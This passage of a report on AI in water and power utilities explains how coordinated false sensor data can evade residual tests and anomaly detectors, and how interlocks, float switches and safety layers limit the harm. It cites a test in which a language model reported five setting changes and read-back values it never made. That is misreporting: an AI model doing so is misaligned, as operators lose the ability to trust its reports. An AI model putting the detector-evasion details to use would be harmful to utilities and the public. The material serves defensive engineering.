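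K-water defends closed-loop dosing on grounds of speed and human error. In a presentation to the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2025), it said operators take more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality. They run a laboratory test, compare the result with a reference table and set the dose by hand. But an advisory model could also remove much of this delay by calculating the dose at once for the operator to approve. Closed-loop dosing has a clearer advantage when nobody is at the screen, for example at a small plant at night.

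Another Korean system leaves plenty of time for approval. The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals* reports that seven AI models predict the coagulant dose every hour, and a virtual copy of the plant tests it before the real plant uses it. This test should catch some bad predictions. But if the virtual plant relies on the same sensors as the models, Xia's results suggest it could pass a wrong dose for the same reason the models predicted it.

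How easily staff can correct an error matters as much as speed. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, and meters after the filters can detect this before the water reaches customers. A mistake in the final dose of disinfectant leaves less time to react, so coagulant dosing is a more reasonable place to start with closed-loop control. Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* describes a US project to test machine-learning control at full scale in wastewater treatment, which may provide evidence on disinfection.

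### Approval without a good explanation

The agencies want operators to understand why a model gives a particular answer, and they recommend tools that try to explain it. But CISA concedes that it is "an open question" whether those tools would be adequate for OT. If they are not, an operator may have to approve advice without being able to judge it. Supporters of closed-loop control could fairly say that such approval adds delay but little safety, and makes the operator responsible for a decision that the model in effect made.

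The agencies' best answer is that operators can often check advice without knowing how the model produced it. If a model recommends stopping a pump because the tank is full, an operator can check the level on a second sensor. This requires enough time and a source of information that the model did not use. Operators may also stop checking once they trust the system.

This answer works less well for forecasts, because no sensor can measure tomorrow's demand. An operator can compare a forecast with one from a simpler model or with demand on a similar day last year, but these comparisons would reveal only a large error. A careful operator could easily approve a forecast that was 3% too low, as in the earlier hot-day example, so the grid would still depend on its reserve.

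## Whether false sensor readings pass the checks utilities run

An operator can check a model's advice against other sensors only if their readings are true. Utilities already run software that looks for bad readings, mainly because meters break. It usually detects an attack that changes only one reading, but it can miss an attack that changes several so that they still agree with each other. How often such an attack succeeds depends on how many sensors the attacker controls and which ones they can't reach.

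### How grid operators find a bad reading

In its simplest form, state estimation, which computes the condition of the whole grid from imperfect readings, starts from this equation:

z = Hx + e

z is the list of meter readings, such as the power flowing through each line. The unknown state x is a list of voltage angles, one for each node of the grid, which determine where power flows. H is a table of numbers that gives the reading each meter should show for any state, and it depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. The last term, e, is the meters' ordinary error.

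A grid has more meters than unknowns. One standard test grid has about 300 unknowns and 1,122 meters, so many readings partly duplicate each other, and no state fits all of them exactly. The software picks the state with the smallest sum of squared gaps between the readings and the values that state implies. A second table, W, gives more weight to the more accurate meters:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The gap that remains, z − Hx̂, is the residual. If the weighted sum of the squared residuals exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm. Operators set the threshold by choosing how often they will accept a false alarm, for example on 5% of checks. After an alarm, the software typically discards the reading whose residual is largest after adjusting for the meter's accuracy, then estimates the state again.

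In a small example, three equally accurate meters read x, 2x and −x, where x is the unknown to be estimated. When x is 10, they show 10, 20 and −10, and every residual is zero. If an attacker changes the first reading to 12, the estimate becomes (12 + 2 × 20 + 10) ÷ 6 = 10.33, and the residuals are about 1.67, −0.67 and 0.33. The software discards the false reading because it has the largest residual, then uses the other two to estimate x as 10 again.

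Whether the alarm sounds depends on how noisy the meters are. The squared residuals add up to 3.33. If the typical meter error is 0.5, the test divides that sum by 0.5² and gets 13.3. This is above 5.99, the threshold that gives 5% false alarms in this case, so the alarm sounds. If the typical error is 1, the result is 3.33 and the false reading passes. An attacker can therefore get a small change past the test without any skill, but it moves the estimate by only 0.33.

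### False readings that agree with each other

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the residual test has a blind spot. Suppose the attacker adds a list of false values a to the readings, and a = Hc for some list of numbers c. The estimate then shifts by c, and the residual stays the same. The proof takes two lines:

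new estimate = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The false readings match a state the grid could really be in, so they are exactly as consistent with each other as the true readings were. *Data-Driven False Data Injection Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) points out that the chance of an alarm is then no higher than the usual false-alarm rate.

In the three-meter example, an attacker who wants to raise the estimate by 2 adds 2, 4 and −2 to the readings.

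| Meters changed | Readings | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 20, −10 | 10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First only | 12, 20, −10 | 10.33 | 1.67, −0.67, 0.33 |
| First and second | 12, 24, −10 | 11.67 | 0.33, 0.67, 1.67 |
| All three | 12, 24, −12 | 12 | 0, 0, 0 |

When the attacker controls two meters, the true reading has the largest residual, so the software would discard it and estimate 12. Grid engineers knew about this problem before 2009, because faulty meters that happen to agree can also make an accurate one look faulty. The third meter, which the attacker doesn't control, is enough to trigger an alarm, but staff would blame that meter unless they had a reason to trust it.

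### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker needs to know H and to control every meter whose reading has to change. Liu and colleagues called these strong requirements, since utilities protect their meters and don't normally publish their grid configurations. But the number of meters can be small, because each node connects to only a few others and a false state at one node affects only the meters around it. On all five test grids, which had from 9 to 300 nodes, the attacker could shift the estimate somewhere on the grid by changing only four readings.

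An attacker who wants to choose where the error occurs must control more meters. On the 300-node grid, ten meters were usually enough to set a chosen false value at one particular node. Changing ten nodes took 55 to 140 meters. An attacker who can't choose which meters to break into needs many more. With a random 30% of the meters, the chance that an undetectable attack existed was about 60% on the 300-node grid and 10% on one with 118 nodes. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) concludes that these attacks generally take close coordination across several meters, although the layout of a grid sometimes lowers the number.

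An attacker doesn't need to know H exactly. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) gives a residual formula in which only the part of the false data that doesn't match any possible state adds to the residual. In the three-meter example, an attacker who wrongly believes that the second meter reads 1.9x would add 2, 3.8 and −2. The estimate would rise to 11.93, and the residuals would be only about 0.07 each, which ordinary meter noise would hide.

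### Learning the grid from its own readings

The 2009 proof uses a simplified, linear model of the grid. More exact estimators use the full equations for alternating current (AC), in which the readings aren't proportional to the grid's state. According to the survey *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), an attacker who knew the operator's latest estimate of that state could still avoid detection, but the estimate would be hard to obtain in practice. Two other studies from 2026 suggest that an attacker could do without the estimate by learning from past data how the meters' readings vary together.

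Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, tested whether false readings pass the residual test on six simulated grids with 14 to 200 nodes. The simulated attacker had 1,440 past sets of readings and knew the general form of the AC equations, but not the grid's line data. Xiao and Weng set the test to flag 5% of true readings. At the standard attack size, 95.1% of the false readings passed, so the test flagged false readings about as often as true ones. Making the attack three times larger lowered the pass rate to 92.4%.

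A learned detector did slightly worse than the residual test, passing 96.9% of the false readings at the standard size. It measured how well a neural network could reproduce each set of readings, which is also a test of whether the readings are consistent with each other. Xiao and Weng argue that no detector of this type can solve the problem, and that utilities need checks based on something other than consistency.

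The attack worked less well when the attacker had little data or controlled few meters. The pass rate fell when the attacker had 144 past readings instead of 1,440. In a test on the 14-node grid, the pass rate declined slowly as the attacker controlled fewer meters, then dropped sharply once the number of meters fell below a certain level.

Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker with less access in *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*. The operator had sensors at only some of the grid's 300 nodes, and the attacker could see and change the readings of 10%, 30%, 60% or 100% of those sensors. The attacker didn't know the grid's layout or which detectors the operator used. Averaged over the four levels of access, the false readings passed the standard residual test 83% of the time and ten machine-learning detectors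 84% of the time. On the study's own measure, the control centre's estimate of how demand was spread across the grid was off by 22%.

These averages include a case in which the attacker controls every sensor, so they are a poor guide to how the weakest attacker would do. They are also pass rates for single hourly readings. If each hour were an independent test, an attack with an 83% pass rate would avoid an alarm for 12 hours in a row only about 11% of the time. Successive hours are probably not independent, so the true figure is likely higher. Still, a long attack of this type would give staff several chances to notice it. The attack in Xiao and Weng's study would not, because its alarms were no more frequent than the usual false ones.

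### Mass balance and duplicate sensors in water systems

Water utilities can run a similar test with a mass balance, which compares the change in a tank's level with the water that flowed in and out. In the earlier tank example, 100 cubic metres flow in and 40 flow out each hour, so the level should rise by 12 cm an hour. An attacker could fake a steady level reading so that the tank overflows unnoticed, but the balance would be off by 12 cm after an hour.

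If the attacker also raises the reported outflow from 40 to 100, the balance works again, since the tank now appears to lose as much water as it gains. This is the same method as adding Hc to a grid's readings, because a mass balance is also a linear equation. Staff might still wonder why the town's water use had more than doubled, especially at night. A flow meter further down the main would still show 40 unless the attacker had changed that reading too.

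A duplicate level sensor is a simpler check, but if both sensors connect to the same PLC, an intruder who has rewritten its program can falsify both readings. When the two sensors disagree, staff can't tell from the readings alone which one is wrong, but a third sensor or a look at the tank can settle it.

### Hiding from a water system's anomaly detector

Anomaly detectors compare many readings at once, which should make false data harder to hide. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an attacker who was already disturbing the pumps or valves could hide the disturbance by changing sensor readings. The tests used a new version of the simulated BATADAL attacks, with 43 sensors, and data from WADI, a small physical water distribution network in Singapore, with 82.

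The main target was a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings and raises an alarm when it reproduces the current ones badly. Even when the attackers concealed nothing, it flagged only 60% of the time under attack on the simulated network and 68% at WADI.

Erba and colleagues compared three ways of hiding an attack. One attacker replayed old readings from a normal day. Another knew the detector and its alarm threshold, and adjusted the readings until they passed. The third knew only that the utility used some kind of neural network, and trained another network on normal data to make the readings disturbed by the attack look ordinary. The table shows how much of the attack time the detector still flagged.

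| Attacker | Sensors controlled | Simulated network | WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No concealment | None | 60% | 68% |
| Replays old readings | All | 0% | 7% |
| Knows the detector | All | 14% | 7% |
| Doesn't know the detector | All | 14% | 31% |
| Replays old readings | Those on one PLC | 36% | 64% |
| Knows the detector | Those on one PLC | 34% | 12% |
| Doesn't know the detector | Those on one PLC | 34% | 36% |
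| Doesn't know the detector or see other sensors | Those on one PLC | 39% | 45% |

Replaying old readings is the easiest method, and it worked best when the attacker controlled every sensor. On the simulated network, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 sensors generally caused more alarms than no concealment at all, because the old readings no longer matched the live ones from the other sensors. The sensors on one PLC were an exception, perhaps because they depend mostly on each other.

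An attacker who knew the detector needed to control far fewer sensors. At WADI, changing the readings of 4 of the 82 sensors cut the flagged share from 68% to 12%. Few outsiders would know a utility's detector and threshold in that much detail. But the attacker without this knowledge also did fairly well, and needed only 16 hours of normal WADI readings to prepare.

The percentages are shares of the moments within attacks, not of whole attacks. If the detector flags 12% of an attack, staff may still get an alarm, but later or for a shorter time. A live trial at WADI gave a more worrying result. Erba and colleagues repeated five disturbances of the plant, and the detector caught four. When they also altered the readings, it caught none. But they could alter all 62 recorded sensors, so the trial doesn't show what an attacker with partial access could do in real time.

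The detectors in this study date from 2017 and 2018, and newer ones may be harder to fool. However, the ten detectors that Islam and colleagues tested on grid data this year also missed most of the false readings. For water systems, Habib and colleagues found that the attack patterns in published datasets are often too limited to show how well a detector would work against a new pattern.

### Intrusion detectors on the grid

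Some detectors look for signs of an intrusion in grid measurements and control-room logs together. Mutua, Nadjm-Tehrani and Matoušek (2025), in *Penetrating the Power Grid*, tried to model a realistic attacker, because many earlier studies had assumed one with complete knowledge of the detector or unlimited attempts to get past it. Their attacker is an insider with administrator access who knows which data the detector uses but not how it works. The insider trains a stand-in detector on captured data, finds changes to the data that get past it, and uses the same changes against the real one.

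The study tested three common types of classifier on data from a physical test grid with two generators and four breakers. Half the examples were attacks, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| Detector | Accuracy on clean data | Very small changes | Small changes | Large changes | Changes aimed at the most influential values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 94.6% | 92.4% | 88.0% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
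| Random forest | 84.7% | 82.7% | 78.4% | 68.0% | 64.2% |
| Naive Bayes | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.9% | 32.1% | 29.3% |

Small changes, which Mutua and colleagues consider the realistic ones, lowered accuracy by only 2 to 7 percentage points. A utility using the best of these detectors would still catch most attacks. The naive Bayes detector was barely better than guessing to begin with, so its collapse matters little.

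The large drops came from changes that simpler checks would probably catch. In one example, the altered data showed a grid frequency of about 62 Hz instead of 60. The attacker changed the reported frequency, not the real one, though Mutua and colleagues take the reading as a sign that the attack could damage equipment. They note that trouble can start above 60.3 Hz, so an ordinary limit alarm should react to a reading of 62. As with GridTroj, an attacker with this much access might have simpler ways to cause harm.

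### Defences and their costs

**Protected meters.** If the attacker can't change a meter's reading, an undetectable attack has to shift the estimated state in a way that fits that reading. In the three-meter example, protecting any one meter rules this out, because any shift in the state would change all three readings. To rule out such attacks on a real grid, a utility has to protect enough meters to calculate the whole state from those alone, which takes at least one for each unknown. For the 300-node test grid, that means about 300 of the 1,122 meters, or more than a quarter.

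Protecting fewer meters still helps, because the attacker must then find a false state that affects only the unprotected ones. It can also bring the attacker below the minimum that Xiao and Weng found. Their method identifies the meters that reveal the most about the rest of the grid, so a utility could use it to decide which to protect first. Protection has to cover the data's whole route to the control centre, because locking a meter's cabinet doesn't stop someone from changing the reading in transit.

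**Authenticated readings.** A device can digitally sign each reading so that the receiver can check which device sent it and whether anyone has altered it since. Many older industrial protocols, the rules by which devices exchange data, don't support such signatures. CISA warned in February 2026 that attackers can therefore "impersonate a device or modify a message in transit", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. Secure versions of these protocols have existed for more than 20 years, but few utilities and manufacturers have adopted them.

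WaterISAC's *CISA Releases "Barriers to Secure OT Communication" Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026) reports that CISA interviewed owners and operators to find out why secure operational technology (OT) protocols have been slow to catch on. One problem is the cost of replacing old equipment. A utility can instead "wrap" the traffic by adding gateways that secure it between parts of the network, but readings are still exposed between the sensor and the gateway. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* adds that fear of systems becoming unavailable remains a major obstacle.

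Signing sensor readings could disrupt operations, because signatures usually rely on digital certificates that expire. If a pump station rejected every reading after the expiry date, its operators couldn't monitor the process. Official advice for buyers of operational technology, published through the FBI's IC3 in January 2025, asks for certificates that "fail loudly" but let critical processes continue. The utility then gets a warning and keeps its readings, though it can't be sure of them until someone renews the certificate.

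Authentication also doesn't show whether a reading was true when the device signed it. If an intruder has changed the program in a PLC, as happened in the 2026 attacks on water systems, the PLC will put a valid signature on a false tank level. Erba and colleagues point out that an attacker could also break into the historian or the computer that runs the detector, both of which receive readings after any check on the network.

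Staff can check a suspect reading against a second sensor that reports through a different device and network. The best evidence here that this works is Xia's grid experiment, in which independent customer meters exposed most of the unsafe requests. However, each extra sensor needs calibration and repair, and ordinary differences between two sensors cause false alarms. A gauge with no data connection is cheap and hard to attack remotely, but it helps only when someone reads it.

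Physical-consistency checks, such as residual tests and mass balances, need few new devices because they use readings the utility already collects. Most of the expense is engineering time. Hydraulic models like the one that won the BATADAL contest need careful calibration to limit false alarms, as Habib and colleagues note. The models also need updating when a valve or pipe changes, and a small utility may not have anyone to do it.

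A utility could also test whether its readings respond to a deliberate change. If staff briefly slow a pump, the flow and pressure should fall, but a replayed recording would not show the drop. Erba and colleagues left such tests out of their study, so it's unclear how the other attackers they studied would have done. An attacker who calculates false readings from the live ones might be able to imitate the response. Changing a pump's speed to test a sensor can also disturb the supply.

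### Which checks hold against which attacker

No single check works against every attacker. The entries below are judgements based on the evidence above, and a capable attacker may fit more than one row.

| Attacker | Checks likely to fail | Checks likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Changes one reading | Limit alarms, if the value looks plausible | Residual tests and mass balances, unless the change is small |
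| Replays old readings from a few sensors | Checks on each sensor alone | Comparison with live readings from the rest of the system |
| Alters readings on the network | Residual tests, if the false values agree | Authentication from the sensor onwards |
| Controls one PLC | Authentication, and duplicate sensors on the same PLC | A sensor that bypasses the PLC |
| Controls many meters and has learned how they relate | Residual tests and most learned detectors | Enough protected meters, or independent ones |
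| Changes records in the historian | Checks on live data | Comparison with a separate copy of the records |
| Falsifies a weather feed | Residual tests, which don't use weather data | The utility's own thermometers |

A false weather feed can make a demand forecast wrong even when every meter on the grid is accurate. State estimation covers only the current state of the grid, so it can't be used to check tomorrow's temperature. A utility could check the feed's temperatures for today against its own thermometers, but it couldn't detect a false forecast this way until the day the forecast was for.

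Research on grids makes a strong case against relying on residual tests alone, or on learned detectors that test for the same thing in a different way. It is less clear that anyone outside a laboratory could control enough meters to exploit this weakness. The attackers behind the 2026 campaigns had little understanding of the processes they disrupted, so even simple checks might have exposed some of their false values. But they controlled PLCs, and any check that takes all of its data from a compromised PLC can fail. For a small town with one tank, a second level sensor that doesn't go through the PLC would probably help more than a better anomaly detector.

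## Whether a wrong AI output reaches pumps, valves and breakers

A false reading that gets past a utility's checks can make a model's output wrong, but the wrong output can hurt people only if it moves equipment. In closed-loop use, where the output controls equipment without an operator's approval, only a rule in the software or a device on the equipment can block a wrong command.

In simulations, false readings quite easily change what pumps do. Harm to people depends more on how much water is in the tanks and whether a safeguard still works when the software is wrong.

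### A tank with less water than the sensor reports

According to *The Pump Scheduling Problem* (2022), a pump schedule should save electricity, avoid the frequent switching that wears out pumps, and replace tank water often enough to keep it fresh. A scheduler therefore has good reasons to leave the pumps off for hours and let a tank run down.

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 m³ of water but its sensor reports 1,300 m³. The town uses 200 m³ an hour, and the utility wants to keep 500 m³ in reserve. The scheduler leaves the pumps off for four hours, which would bring the tank down to 500 m³ if the sensor's reading were correct.

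| Hours with the pumps off | Reported volume (m³) | True volume (m³) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,300 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,100 | 800 |
| 2 | 900 | 600 |
| 3 | 700 | 400 |
| 4 | 500 | 200 |

After four hours nobody has lost water, but if the pumps then fail to start, the town has one hour's supply left instead of two and a half. It also has much less water for fighting a fire. As with a false demand forecast on the grid, the error uses up the margin that the utility was keeping for other problems.

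When the scheduler runs the tank down to its reserve, the volume left is:

true volume at the end = reserve − sensor error

Here that is 500 − 300 = 200 m³. The tank would run dry before the pumps started if the error were larger than the reserve. With an error of 600 m³, for example, the scheduler would leave the pumps off for five and a half hours, but the water would run out after five.

A mass balance would probably not catch this error, because the reported volume falls by 200 m³ an hour, which matches the flow meters. The reported volume and the flow readings would disagree only when the error first appeared, and an attacker could hide even that by introducing the error slowly.

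A float switch is a simple safeguard that doesn't use the level sensor. It floats on the water and closes an electrical contact when the surface drops to a certain height. A switch set at 400 m³ would start the pumps after three hours. If they deliver 300 m³ an hour, the tank would be back at 500 m³ an hour later. The switch has to keep the pumps running until the level recovers, because the scheduler is still using a reading of 700 m³ and might turn them off.

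The wiring determines whether the float switch would work during an attack. If the switch only sends a signal to the PLC, an intruder who has rewritten the PLC's program can make it ignore the signal. An electrician can instead wire the switch into the pump's starter, so that the switch works whatever the PLC does. The utility still has to test the switch, since floats can stick. A pump that can start by itself is also dangerous to anyone repairing it, so crews need to isolate its power first.

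If the water level sensor reads too low, a high-level switch can cut power to the pumps before the tank overflows, and an overflow pipe can carry any excess somewhere safe.

### Experiments with false readings in pump control

In *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, Albustami and Taha (2025) simulated attacks on conventional scheduling software, which chooses the cheapest pump speeds that meet demand. On one standard test network, they altered readings near a single pump by at most 5% for five hours. The false readings passed both the physical checks and the anomaly detector, and pumping costs over 24 hours rose by 62.74%. Much of the increase came from running the pump at inefficient speeds.

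The real increase would probably be smaller, because the simulated scheduler could choose any speed down to zero, while utilities normally set a minimum to protect the pump. On a smaller network, the attack had no effect for several hours, probably because the pump was off and any sudden change in its readings would have raised an alarm.

In another of their tests, random false readings led the software to draw an extra 138 m³ of water from a tank over eight hours, which would be more than half an hour's supply in the example above. But random changes break the mass balance, so a utility that checks it should notice them, while the attacks that could stay hidden mostly cost money.

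Learned pump controllers have had fewer tests of this kind. For the master's thesis *Optimal Real-Time Control of a Water Distribution System undergoing cyber-attacks*, Salaorni (2021) used reinforcement learning to train a controller to run two pumps that filled two tanks in a simulated town. The training used normal data, and each test week contained four attacks. Each attack falsified one tank's reported level for 18 hours, making the tank appear almost empty or almost full.

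A second version trained on some weeks with attacks and some without. It also received a signal whenever an attack was under way, as if the utility had a perfect anomaly detector. The table shows the share of requested water that each version delivered and Salaorni's rating of the overflow risk.

| Water demand | First version, no attacks | First version, attacks | Second version, attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
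| Very low | 86.4%, high risk | 86.4%, high risk | 95.3%, low risk |
| Low | 86.4%, high risk | 86.3%, high risk | 94.7%, low risk |
| Medium | 85.9%, moderate risk | 86.0%, moderate risk | 93.1%, low risk |
| High | 85.4%, low risk | 85.4%, low risk | 90.2%, very low risk |

Salaorni wrote that the attacks "totally fooled" the first version of the controller when demand was low. The false readings showed both tanks almost empty, so the controller detected no risk of overflow. But the overflow risk was just as high without attacks, because the controller had too little training and tended to leave the pumps on. The experiment therefore can't show how much harm the false readings added.

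The second version did better, but not necessarily because it recognised the attacks. It usually ran one pump at a time, and Salaorni thought it might not be using the attack signal at all. A conference abstract from the same project, *Optimal real-time control of water distribution systems undergoing cyber-physical attacks* (Murillo, Salaorni and colleagues, 2022), reports that the controller met demand without overflowing the tanks, but in the thesis only the second version did this.

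Utilities have some reason to want these controllers. In *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a controller of the same type made a simulated network more resilient than ordinary tank-level rules did. A utility could keep those rules as a fallback, but they also depend on the level sensor, so they would need a backup such as a float switch.

### Pressure, burst pipes and contaminated groundwater

Water utilities control pressure with pumps and valves. They need enough pressure to supply people on high ground, but too much increases leaks and can burst old pipes. Engineers often measure pressure as the height of water it could support, so 40 metres of pressure could push water 40 metres up a vertical pipe.

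Suppose a controller aims for a pressure of 40 metres but its sensor reads 15 metres too low. The controller will raise the true pressure to 55 metres while the display shows 40. A sound main could probably withstand this, but a corroded one might burst. A relief valve, which opens by itself when the pressure exceeds a set limit, would protect the pipe only if that limit were below 55 metres. If the sensor reads too high, the controller lowers the pressure instead, which a relief valve can't prevent.

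Some utilities reported pressure loss in July 2026. Low pressure is a health risk because it can let dirty water into a main through cracks. Normally the pressure inside a main is much higher than in the soil around it, so water leaks out. If the pressure inside falls below the pressure outside, water flows in. For a pipe one metre below the top of the groundwater, this happens when the pressure at the crack drops below about one metre of water. The water that enters may contain sewage if a leaking sewer runs nearby.

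A small drop in pressure is unlikely to let germs into the pipes. The pressure has to fall almost to nothing, as it might near a burst main, on high ground or after a tank runs dry. A pump that stops suddenly can also send a brief wave of low pressure through the pipes. Chlorine in the water may kill some of the germs, but utilities can't rely on it to kill them all, so they may tell customers to boil water until tests show it is safe.

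Tanks on high ground limit this danger because gravity maintains the pressure as long as they contain water. Slow-closing valves and surge tanks soften pressure waves. These devices work without software, but a scheduler that empties the elevated tank removes one of the main protections.

### Chemical dosing from a false quality reading

Many dosing controllers adjust the chemical feed until a sensor in the treated water shows the target level. If the sensor reads 0.5 milligrams per litre too low, the controller adds about 0.5 too much and then stops increasing the dose. A sensor stuck below the target is more dangerous, because the reading never reaches the target and the controller keeps raising the dose until something else stops it.

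For example, a plant treating 100 m³ of water an hour needs 200 grams of chlorine an hour for a dose of 2 milligrams per litre. If the reading sticks at 1, the dose rises until the pump reaches its maximum. A pump that can deliver only 400 grams an hour limits the dose to 4 milligrams per litre, while one that can deliver 2,000 grams would allow 20. (These figures ignore the chlorine that reacts with dirt in the water.)

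The smaller pump is a good safeguard, but if the flow falls to 50 m³ an hour at night, the same 400 grams gives 8 milligrams per litre. An interlock can lower the maximum feed when the flow falls and stop the pump when there is no flow. Neither the smaller pump nor the interlock protects against a reading that sticks too high. Such a reading makes the controller cut the chlorine, perhaps to zero, and germs may survive treatment. The plant would need a minimum dose or an independent chlorine sensor to prevent this.

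Dosing by a trained controller is harder to limit when chemicals enter the network at several places. *Optimizing Chlorination in Water Distribution Systems via Surrogate-assisted Neuroevolution* (2026) trains controllers for a simulated network with five injection stations, using chlorine readings from 17 places and flow readings from two pipes. The controllers are trained to reduce infection risk and chlorine use while keeping chlorine within limits, evenly spread across the network and steady over time. Their injection settings can range from 0 to 10,000 milligrams per litre, so safe dosing in the simulation depends on what the controller has learned. A real station should have a much narrower range that the model can't change.

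An attacker can also falsify dosing data at a plant that has no AI. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) simulated fluoride dosing with an ordinary controller, based on data from a plant in Malaysia. The simulated attacker altered both the commands and the readings, so the actual fluoride level could change while the reported value stayed near its target. The attack was harder to hide when the attacker's model of the plant was inaccurate. Even without an attack, a change in dose began to show in the treated water only after 27 minutes, so some badly dosed water would pass before any controller could respond.

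Mattos and colleagues also reviewed 30 public cyberattacks on water facilities over 11 years and found that none contaminated the water supply. They credit this largely to operators who switched to manual control. However, the review came before the 2026 campaign, and the attackers in those cases rarely hid what they were doing. In a reported attack on a Norwegian dam, the intruders tried to enter a value of 999%, which a simple limit on inputs would reject.

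### Breakers and protection relays

Staff have much less time to respond to a problem on the electricity grid than in a water system, so the grid depends more on automatic protection. A protection relay measures the current or voltage at a piece of equipment and opens a breaker if the value is dangerous. It can do this in a fraction of a second without waiting for the control centre. If an AI system overloads a line, the relay should disconnect the line before it is badly damaged.

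However, disconnecting the line may leave customers without power. Suppose two parallel lines are each carrying 80 MW and can carry up to 100 MW. A false reading leads a learned controller to open the breaker on one of them. The other line must then carry 160 MW, so its relay disconnects it too. The relay has protected the line from damage, but everyone who depended on the two lines loses power. An interlock or a conventional power-flow check could have blocked the first command because the remaining line couldn't carry the load.

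The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal followed a similar pattern on a much larger scale. Protection that is sensible for one plant can make matters worse for the whole grid.

A wrong output can also become a physical action in systems that control batteries. In *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control*, Li, Topcu and Chinchali (2022) fed forged demand data to a simulated controller for grid batteries. Its control cost, a score the controller tries to keep low, rose by 8,500%. This increase is a poor measure of harm to people, because the score can rise greatly without any customer losing power.

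Operators can't always make equipment safe by turning it off. Cutting power to a line in dry, windy weather can prevent a wildfire, and Stewart and colleagues argue that AI systems should allow a temporary outage to avoid deaths or serious injuries. But stopping a water pump can lower the pressure enough to let groundwater into the pipes. Engineers therefore have to define a safe state for each process, and sometimes for different conditions in the same process.

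### Software checks on AI commands

Engineers can put a software check between the model and the equipment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Control for Water Distribution Networks* proposes a supervisor that assesses in real time whether a learned water controller is behaving safely. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a similar check for language models that plan how to recover from faults. The check tests each plan against interlocks, operating limits and the physics of the process, and the system uses a safe fallback if no plan passes.

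*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes one of the few tests on real equipment, in which language models adjusted a building's air-handling system over 14 runs. Every command had to pass through a safety layer, which refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setting that the model was not allowed to change in that run. The layer worked as intended, but a model that breaks the rules this often would be a poor choice for equipment without such a layer.

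In one run of the same tests, a model reported five changes to a setting over more than three hours without sending any commands. For four of the changes, it gave values that it had supposedly read back from the equipment. The safety layer couldn't prevent this because there was no command to check. At a water plant, an operator might believe that the model had raised the chlorine dose when nothing had changed.

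Xia found on a simulated grid that a software check is much weaker if it relies on the same false reading as the model. In *Neuro-Agentic Control*, Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues (2026) used recorded data from the SWaT testbed to test a system in which a language model proposed ways to drain a tank before it overfilled. A forecasting model then estimated the result of each proposal, and the system rejected any expected to make matters worse. The system prevented 5 of 15 simulated breaches of the level limit, compared with 4 and 2 when it used other forecasting models. None of the actions it chose was physically invalid.

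But ten breaches still happened, and the successes are less clear than they look. Some attacks represented a faulty or corrupted sensor, so the real tank might not have been filling at all. The system would then drain a tank with a normal amount of water, and its forecast would show the danger falling because it started from the false reading.

### Physical safeguards and their limits

Safeguards on the equipment differ in what they can stop, and most protect against an error in only one direction.

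| Safeguard | Harm it can limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Unsafe commands, such as running a pump against a closed valve | Everything, if it exists only as code in a tampered PLC |
| Relief valve | Excess pressure in pipes and boilers | Low pressure |
| Dosing-pump limit | Large overdoses | Underdoses, and overdoses when the flow is low |
| Protection relay | Damage from overloads and short circuits | Loss of supply after it disconnects equipment |
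| Safety instrumented system | Dangerous conditions that need a coordinated shutdown | Tampering with the safety system itself |

A safety instrumented system is a separate control system used only to bring the process to a safe state. It normally has its own sensors, controller, and valves or switches. At a power station, it might cut the fuel to a boiler when the flame goes out, before unburned gas can build up and explode. Large plants with dangerous processes are the most likely to have one, while small waterworks more often depend on interlocks and float switches.

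Separate safety systems can be targets too. In 2017, attackers used malware called Triton to tamper with the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The malware could rewrite the program that controlled when equipment shut down. The attack went wrong when the controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, and investigators then found the malware. The United States later linked the attack to a Russian government research institute.

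Nobody was hurt, but an attacker who controlled the safety system could have shut the plant down, or disabled its protection and then used the ordinary controls to create a dangerous condition. The plant was not a utility and the attack did not involve AI, but it is relevant because engineers often justify closed-loop control by pointing to the safety system behind it. That argument is much weaker if an attacker can reach both the control system and the safety system through the same network.

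Some controllers have a physical key switch that can block changes to their program. At the Saudi plant, staff had reportedly left the switch in the position that allowed changes. In July 2026, after at least one victim found altered PLC programs, the FBI and EPA recommended that water utilities keep the switch in the position that blocks changes except during updates. They also warned staff to check the program before turning the key, because doing so could lock in a tampered version.

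Relief valves and hard-wired float switches are harder to attack remotely because they have no program to change, but they can still fail through rust, dirt or neglect. A utility therefore gets more protection from combining a simple device with a separate safety controller than from using either alone.

### The Idaho ranking of AI uses

Some uses of AI need more protection than others. In their September 2025 assessment for Idaho National Laboratory, Stewart and colleagues ranked uses on the electricity grid by how bad the results could be if someone corrupted the model or its data. They considered the size and length of a power cut, danger to people, equipment damage, cost, and several other factors. They also rated the consequences of not using AI for some of these uses.

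| Use of AI | Example of what could go wrong | Consequence if the AI is corrupted | Consequence of not using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
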